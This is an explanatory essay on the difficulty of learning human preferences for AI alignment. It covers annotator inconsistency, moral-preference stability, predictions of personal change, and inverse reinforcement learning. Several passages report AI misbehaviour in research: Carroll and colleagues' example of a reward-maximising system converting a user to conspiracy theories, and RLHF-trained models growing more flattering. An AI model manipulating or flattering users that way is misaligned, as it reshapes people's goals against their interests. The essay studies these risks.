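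Ghafouri and colleagues applied the method to PRISM and to *PluriHarms*, a dataset about harmful requests for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues accepted less similar pairs than in PRISM. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

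They then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

### How inconsistent were the annotators?

The two headline rates include many differences that may be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the replies differed, and a person can sensibly score different replies differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM, using the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs.

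The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, while in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. One of those four asked about school records, and the version that requested more personal details received an average rating of 51, compared with 28 for the other. Ghafouri and colleagues expected this difference, but they would still count a person who rated the two prompts this way towards the 35.7%. By their own classification, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings went in the expected direction.

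A stricter, more informative count includes only people who rated equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, or who rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. This gives 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

Two of the equivalent pairs show why the averages matter too. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of people rated the versions more than 30 points apart, including one person who gave 100 and 0, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding annotators would solve the problem for the app pair, but for the reactor pair it would only give a more precise estimate of two conflicting answers. The reactor prompts are arguably not equivalent, since one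 mentions maximising power output. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent.

The 44 identical repeats in PRISM are better evidence of instability, but they are very few and may not all come from separate occasions. After the opening message, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two replies from the same model at every turn, and some of these pairs may have been word for word the same. For example, one participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies to a thank-you message, which could easily have appeared side by side. If so, the scores reflect how the participant handled a meaningless comparison rather than whether their opinion lasts.

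The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a real preference about it. All 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges therefore went into that category, a result that reflects the coding rule as much as the participants. A participant might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it and 50 because nothing is special about it. That would explain two of the three scores for "Hi there!", but it would not easily explain the 10. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

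### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts by theme and dividing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings are as scattered within a theme as across themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

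But careful people can also get a high ratio. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the requests get worse, and rates five prompts about fraud the same way. Their ratio is about 1. Another annotator gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every fraud prompt 20, whatever it asks, and gets a ratio of 0. The second annotator scores better on this measure despite paying less attention to the requests.

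This is a serious problem for PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected mostly borderline ones. Average human ratings correlated at 0.59 with the intended levels of harm, so attentive annotators should produce some of the variation in ratings within a theme.

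Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. But annotators who react to an alarming topic without distinguishing between requests could produce the same result, and their ratings may be too strict.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the details in the appendix. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, close to 18.6%, but a developer would not apply both filters.

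Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. There is some evidence that the unfiltered ratings are useful. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had returning participants talk to several models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models trained on the 2023 ratings to a generic model, which would be surprising if the ratings were mostly noise. Training on a person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. Individual preferences may have been unstable, or about 46 ratings per person may have been too few. The trained models also became wordier and more flattering, so ratings can predict what people will like without showing what they would want on reflection.

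### Could inattention or better statistics explain it?

People may give inconsistent ratings because they are bored. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain. This is only partly convincing, because people can pass an attention check and still lose interest by the fifth greeting, and carelessness may well be more common on dull or technical items. But inattention is a less natural explanation for the reactor prompts, where the wording shifted the average by 15 points.

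Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem. A developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is and how much ratings of each item vary, then give less weight to noisy answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that an uninformative answer needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording.

For non-attitudes, it may make little practical difference whether a model learns to ignore ratings of greetings or a developer deletes them. Constructed preferences are harder to handle. A statistical model can estimate that one wording of the reactor request scores 15 points higher than the other, but it can't determine which score reflects people's real view, or whether they have one.

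### When the same word means different things

Developers can also misunderstand people's answers even when their preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" as an example. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could rate consistently, so a developer would not detect the misunderstanding by repeating the questions.

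"Truthful" has the same problem. The PRISM participants who explained the word meant different things by it, from following experts to hearing every side. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that most of those who asked for truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate", which don't show which meaning they had in mind. In one conversation, a participant asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda.

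Suppose 60 annotators think a truthful reply gives the expert consensus, and 40 think it presents every side. When they choose the more truthful of two replies, the one that gives the consensus beats the one that presents every side by 60 to 40, and would do so again next week. The result only shows how many annotators use "truthful" in each way, but a developer might conclude that the winning reply is slightly more truthful, or that 40 people made a mistake.

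The PRISM answers don't show how common such conflicts are, because a person who asked for expert sources may also have wanted to hear every side. When two of the researchers independently coded a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute much of the disagreement to stable differences in how the coders understood categories such as "Helpful".

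People may use the same words to describe different goals. Two financial advisers may both say they act in the client's interest when one means the highest return and the other means the smallest chance of a loss. To find such differences, a researcher has to ask people what they mean or compare how different groups use the same term.

### Does reflection make a preference real?

Suppose a client who has never thought about retirement spends an hour with an independent adviser, learns what the options cost, and decides to stop work at 60. The client did not have this goal before the meeting, but it would be odd to call it fake for that reason, because every goal forms at some point and many form in response to a question.

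Reflection can also help people resolve conflicts between their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals, and six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend telling people about the trade-offs when asking them about particular values. They cite a study in which making a model warmer also made it less accurate. Someone who had asked for both warmth and accuracy would then have to decide which mattered more, and the developer would learn a priority that the original request had left out.

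One objection is that whoever chooses the information and leads the discussion can shape the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewers became more and more directive with students who resisted. Three students changed their answers only after seeing how they could repeatedly lose points, and two refused to change, insisting that their original answers were how they really felt. The student who priced bet A at 550 could have satisfied the interviewer by naming a price he didn't believe in. Answers that become consistent under this kind of pressure may be no closer to what the person wants.

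A reflective preference is a good basis for deciding what to do next if it doesn't depend too much on how the discussion went. Researchers can check this by giving similar groups the same facts in a different order or in different words. If most clients in one group want to retire at 60 and most in the other want to keep working, the presentation probably caused the difference. Even a preference that passes this test can't explain an earlier choice. An adviser who spends an hour thinking about why they sold fund A last March may come to care sincerely about low fees, and say so whenever asked, even if they didn't consider fees in March.

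## How do goals change after they are recorded?

Suppose a client tells a researcher in January that they want their savings to grow as fast as possible, and in June that they want to avoid losses. Both answers may be honest, and the researcher may have recorded both correctly. The difference could have at least four causes.

- *Noise.* The client has no firm view or wasn't concentrating, and might say "growth" again in July.
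- *New information.* The client has learned that the fastest-growing funds can lose 40% of their value in a year. They want a comfortable retirement, as they did in January, but now expect a different fund to provide it.
- *A lasting change in values.* The client has had a child and now cares more about security.
- *Influence.* An adviser, a researcher or an AI system has steered the client towards the new answer.

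These causes can overlap, since an AI system can influence someone by telling them something true. In principle, a researcher can test for each of them. A change caused by noise should reverse for no reason, while a change based on new information should reverse if the information turns out to be false. To detect influence, the researcher can compare the client with similar clients who never used the AI system. But two answers, one from January and one from June, aren't enough for any of these tests.

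### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's answers change within days. They asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes.

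Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

In the easiest of the six comparisons, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four facts favoured each patient. For example, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours after the operation and had committed no violent crimes. Patient B had committed two, but had more children, would gain more years of life and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

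Keswani and colleagues define *response stability* as

number of times the participant made their more common choice / number of times the comparison appeared.

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would score 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

A rate of 20% is worse than it sounds. Whichever patient a person chose more often counts as their usual choice, so the score can't fall below 0.5. Even someone who tossed a coin for six answers would appear to depart from their usual choice only 34% of the time on average. Two answers picked at random from the ten given by the person who scored 0.8 will differ 36% of the time, which is the rate that matters to a developer who asks once and checks once.

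*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller forerunner of this study. It recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, and questioned them in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When a comparison divided the participants, people departed from their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. When almost everyone agreed, participants in the second experiment did so less than 1% of the time. They also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Careless clicking therefore probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency.

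### Did the participants' values change?

Response stability can't distinguish a change of mind from indecision. A participant who answers A, A, A, B, B, B and one who answers A, B, A, B, A, B both score 0.5. The first may have adopted new values halfway through, while the second probably never had a settled view.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random noise. Participants changed their answers more often when a comparison was difficult for them personally, when they weighed more of the facts, and when they took longer to answer. But noise alone could produce the link with difficulty. Suppose a participant gives each patient a score and chooses according to the formula that developers use for reward models. The participant will choose a patient who leads by two points 88% of the time, and one who leads by half a point 62% of the time. They will therefore change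 their answer more often on close comparisons, even if their values never change.

To look for changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues also measured *model stability*. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, which estimated how much weight the participant gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

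(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is 0.70. Identical predictions give 1.

The models agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, as we would expect if people's values were drifting, but the correlation was only −0.12. Two models of the same person can also disagree when that person's values haven't changed, because each model is based on just 60 noisy choices.

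Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the midpoint of each measure, which left 147 people stable on both, 153 unstable on both, and 104 stable on only one. Over the sessions, people in the stable group came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well, though a tired participant may not realise that tiredness was the reason.

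People in the unstable group kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues report that this shift grew from session to session, but their measure is a running total of the changes, so it could never have gone down.

### Are unstable people harder to predict?

Keswani and colleagues trained personal models on 80% of each participant's choices and tested them on the rest. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on choices pooled from all participants. This reduced the gap between the groups to 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal models for every group.

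Noise could explain these gaps, since random choices can't be predicted reliably. A better test of whether people were changing is to train a model on one session and see whether its errors increase over the later ones. For the unstable group, errors increased in three of four such tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. A constant amount of noise would have made the model equally inaccurate throughout, so something behind these people's choices was probably changing, though it could have been their attention rather than their values.

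The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors who allocate real kidneys might be more consistent. Participants who completed all five sessions took about eight days, which is too short to show what happens to people's goals over years, when they may change jobs, have children or fall ill.

### Do people foresee how much they will change?

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argued that people underestimate how much they will change, so a developer may not be able to find out how long people's goals will last by asking them. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through a television show's website. Some participants described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, the predictions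 of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both covered the same decade of life.

People predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. This was true of their personality, the importance they gave to ten values such as security and success, and favourites such as music, food and best friend. In a smaller study of 170 people, those asked about seeing their current favourite band in ten years offered to pay 61% more than those asked about seeing their old favourite now. But Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that people know things about an old favourite that they can't know about a current one. They may have disliked its later albums, or already seen it live several times.

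The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection to Quoidbach and colleagues' method, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Suppose someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. Their best single prediction is 50, the average of 35 and 65. The method would count this as a prediction of no change.

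Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. Their study of favourites has a similar weakness, though. If someone thinks each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, their best answer for each is "the same", so they will appear to predict no changes although they expect two.

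The studies also relied on people's memories of their past selves. To check these memories, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two measurements was 0.52. In their own study, the similarity was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. This suggests that people's memories were more accurate than their predictions, but the American survey used a different questionnaire.

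Studies that follow the same people over time are more convincing, but they have not settled the dispute. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, examined 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. They found that most people did not underestimate how much their rating would change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed data from the same survey and concluded that people do systematically underestimate change.

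The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) report that people predicted an average change of 0.82 points in either direction and experienced one of 0.97. They found that 36% of participants expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Underestimating change was therefore more common than overestimating it, but most people did not underestimate it.

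Noise could account for some of the 0.15-point gap. Suppose a person's satisfaction never changes but lies halfway between 7 and 8, so they pick one of the two at random whenever asked. They would be right to predict no change, but their ratings on two occasions would still differ by half a point on average, and a researcher would conclude that they had underestimated how much they would change.

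Values and personality are closer to goals than life satisfaction is. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked both in 358 students and new graduates, over a year in one study and four months in another. On average, participants predicted less change than their later answers showed, mainly because they didn't foresee changes for the worse. In the first study, people whose personality ratings fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had predicted a rise of 4.

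But one measure, a ten-item personality questionnaire, did not fit the pattern. It was more reliable than the five-item version, with a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.80 between answers given two weeks apart. We would expect this exception if noise had exaggerated how much people changed on the less reliable measure.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated personality traits as changing less than almost anything else. But data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys showed that average levels of these traits change about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. These are changes in population averages, so they don't show whether individuals can predict their own future. Even so, a developer shouldn't put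 much weight on a person's assurance that their goals will stay the same.

### Experiences that nobody can assess in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even an unbiased person cannot foresee some changes. In Paul's terms, having a first child can be both *epistemically transformative*, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by doing it, and *personally transformative*, meaning that it changes what they care about most.

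In standard decision theory, a person estimates how good each outcome would be for them and picks the option with the best prospects. Paul argues that someone without children can't do this for parenthood, because they don't know what it would be like for them and having a child may replace the values they used to make the estimate. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

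People deciding whether to have children could ask parents. If most parents are glad they had children, that seems a good reason to expect the same. Paul accepts that such evidence exists, but argues that people who relied on it alone would be setting aside their own point of view on a choice about their own life. Parents also answer after their values have changed, so someone who dreads becoming a person who talks only about their children may not be reassured to hear that such people are happy.

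If Paul is right, better questions can't solve the problem. A childless client who says they will always put their career first may be describing their present values accurately. The researcher can learn what the client values as a parent only by asking again after the child is born.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system may change the people it is trying to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. It starts from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The system tries to maximize its total reward, and the rule that determines the rewards never changes.

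In Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the rule can change because the person can. They write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The symbol θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can affect θ, so the same person may value the same action differently at different times.

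Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes this content and values seeing it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. If the system stops showing it to him, he returns to his original state. The table shows the total value of showing Bob conspiracy content at every step, judged by his original values and by his values as a conspiracy theorist. It counts doing nothing as 0, which fits their results.

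| Number of steps | Bob as he is at each step | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because converting him loses 100 at the first step but gains 100 at every later one. Conversion is the best way to earn the reward, so nobody has to instruct the system to manipulate Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems have a similar incentive when developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

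Maximising Bob's initial goals seems safer if the system learns them before he has seen any conspiracy theories, because it will then never show him any. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns them, it will keep showing him the content, and if he loses interest for some other reason, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because as long as the content keeps him converted, he will say he wants more of it.

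Helping someone pursue their initial goals can also turn them against those goals. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant that acts on this wish will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still acting on his original wish.

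A system that looked only one step ahead would not try to convert Bob, since converting him starts with a loss. But it might recommend clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust its recommendations less later. A system that planned further ahead could predict that drop in trust and avoid clickbait.

Bob's payoffs also don't show whether his earlier or later preferences are right. A child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves to play could have identical payoffs, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

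### Eight ways to choose whose goals count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a developer could give to an AI system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward the system for changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old goals |
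| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May prevent the system from doing much |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward clickbait |
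| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last objective allows only options that leave no version of the person worse off than if the system did nothing. Of these options, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing is allowed, because original Bob objects to everything else.

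Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Because their examples are deliberately simple, the results show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows how every version of the person would judge every action. Real systems would have to learn this from data, which makes the problem harder.

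Ordinary RLHF has been compared to the final-reward objective because people rate a reply after they have read it. If the reply flatters or misleads them, it has already influenced them by the time they rate it. The dataset would then record a sincere preference that the model helped to create.

### Which version should a dataset represent?

A past choice should be explained by the goal the person had at the time, since a goal formed later can't have caused it. It is harder to say which goals an AI assistant should follow when it acts for someone today. One answer is the latest ones, because the person is entitled to change their mind and has to live with the result. Carroll and colleagues test this answer with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Following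 her latest request respects her present choice but defeats the purpose of her earlier instruction, which she gave because she expected to be tempted.

Another answer is to follow what Alice would want if she were calm, well informed and free of bias. This avoids automatically favoring either the earlier or the later Alice. But nobody can observe what this ideal Alice wants, so the developer would have to guess, and might record their own opinion about what is good for her.

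A developer could also average a person's answers over time, which makes sense if the answers differ only because of noise. But suppose a client wants 80% of their savings in shares, then lowers that to 20% because they retire. If they were asked twice before retiring and twice after, their average answer would be 50%, which they never wanted.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on why the answers changed, but a developer often won't know the reason when collecting the data. Storing each answer with its date is therefore safer than replacing the old one or keeping only an average. If the developer later learns that the client retired, they can use the last two answers. If they learn that an AI system had been urging the client to avoid shares, the last two answers may not show what the client would have wanted without that advice. The first two may not either, because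 the client might have become more cautious anyway.

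## Can goals be inferred from behaviour instead?

A developer who doesn't trust what the client said in January and June could look at what the client did with the money instead. Behavioural data has advantages because platforms already collect it in huge quantities, people usually have to give something up when they choose, and the developer doesn't have to ask a question that might change the answer (though people who know an algorithm is tracking them may act to steer it). But to infer a goal from a choice, the developer has to assume something about how people choose, and can't check that assumption from the choices alone.

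### Working backwards from choices

Economists who study revealed preference traditionally assume that people choose rationally. On that assumption, a client who could have bought fund A or fund B and bought A preferred A. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) object that people are often far from rational, and that irrelevant changes in how the options are presented can alter their choices.

Computer scientists have a more general method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Instead of training a system to earn a known reward, the developer has an algorithm observe behaviour and work out which reward would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions about how the two are connected. One is that people always choose the best action. Another, *causal entropy maximisation*, is roughly that people act as randomly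 as they can while still earning a high reward. The third is *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)).

V(a) is the value of action a to the person, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action.

Suppose someone on a diet can finish dinner with fruit, cake or nothing, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to them. If β is 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The dieter therefore chooses fruit 67% of the time, cake 24% and nothing 9%. If β is 0, each option has a one-third chance. If β is 3, the dieter chooses fruit 95% of the time. (With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that developers use for reward models.)

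An observer who saw only the percentages could run the calculation backwards and find that the values are one point apart, but only if they knew β. If they assumed β was 2, they would conclude the values were half a point apart.

### How a repeated mistake becomes a preference

Now suppose that the dieter sincerely wants to skip dessert, but eats cake on 24 evenings out of 30 and regrets it every time. With β = 1, the formula implies that the dieter values eating cake log(24/6) ≈ 1.39 points more than skipping it. If the dieter kept eating cake at the same rate, recording more evenings wouldn't correct the error, because it is systematic.

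The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, so it always infers that a person most values the option they choose most often. It can't describe someone who does the wrong thing four evenings out of five. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

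Evans and colleagues' solution is to build particular kinds of mistake into the model. One is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. Suppose cake gives the dieter 6 points of pleasure at once, skipping it gives 10 points of satisfaction an hour later, and k is 1. At the table, cake is worth 6 and skipping it is worth 10/2 = 5, so the dieter eats the cake. Five hours earlier, cake was worth 6/6 = 1 and skipping it was worth 10/7 = 1.43, so the dieter planned to skip it.

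A dieter who expects to give in to temptation may stop keeping cake in the house. Evans and colleagues tested a similar case with a simulated character who could eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café. The character chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, but on the other trip it reached the café by a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred a preference for doughnuts. The model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour.

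*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption about people's irrationality harms inferences about their goals. The people were simulated because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inference. When the simulated people had a systematic bias but the algorithm assumed their errors were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed random errors.

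Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about goals than rational behaviour does. In their simulation, far-sighted drivers merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged if they didn't. An algorithm that knew a driver was short-sighted could therefore infer from the manoeuvre whether the driver cared a lot about speed.

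These results come mostly from very small artificial worlds, and mathematical work is less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to work out what would be best for them. So even a developer who knew exactly what kind of weakness the dieter has might be unable to infer what the dieter wants.

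### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn with no assumptions about people's mistakes. They describe a person using three things:

- The *policy*, π, is what the person does in every possible situation.
- The *reward function*, R, is how much the person values each action in each situation.
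- The *planner*, p, is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will.

The planner p, reward function R and policy π are related by p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the dieter would do on evenings that never happen. The observer then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

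Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. A planner that always leads the dieter to eat cake would fit a goal of losing weight, gaining weight or collecting stamps.

That planner is an absurd account of a person, but the dieter's behaviour doesn't rule it out. The following five explanations fit that behaviour equally well.

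| What the dieter wants | How the dieter acts on it |
|---|---|
| To lose weight | Plans sensibly but gives in to cake when it is nearby |
| To gain weight | Does what the dieter in the first row would do if they had the opposite goal |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the best action |
| To do the opposite of what they do | Always picks the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

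All five make the same prediction for every evening, so watching the dieter for longer can't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI system does for the dieter, its choice would be at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made under some possible goal.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

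1. Any explanation has to produce the dieter's behaviour when the planner is applied to the goal. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. It takes very little extra code to turn a program for the behaviour into one of the absurd explanations. For example, the developer can add a rule that gives 1 point to whatever the dieter does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the most points.
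3. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation has to contain more. It must specify how strongly cake tempts the dieter, when the temptation fades, and which evenings were lapses and which were treats.

If the dieter's behaviour took 1,000 lines of code to describe, the absurd explanations might take 1,010 and the sensible one 1,500. Someone who preferred the simplest explanation would conclude that the dieter always wants to do exactly what they do.

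The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail an account of human error needs. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this step, simplicity would not be enough to identify a person's goal. If a developer reverses both the goal and the planner in the sensible explanation, the changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The new program is barely longer, but it describes a dieter who wants to gain weight.

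The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages but acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

Asking the dieter doesn't solve the developer's problem, because saying "I want to lose weight" is also something the dieter does, and so is part of the policy. A dieter who wants to gain weight and always acts against their own goals might say it too. The developer can use the statement only by assuming that what people say about their goals usually reflects those goals.

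### Do people share enough assumptions?

Hardly anyone would believe that the dieter is trying to gain weight and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions, called *normative assumptions*, that they didn't get from observing behaviour. If a developer can give the same assumptions to an algorithm, the theorem no longer rules out inferring goals from behaviour.

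In another of their examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want to win money, and think from the cards that the opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and think from the opponent's confidence that the opponent's hand is stronger. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer could tell which goal the player has by watching what the player does after seeing the opponent's cards, but only with the modest assumption that the player generally tries to get what they want.

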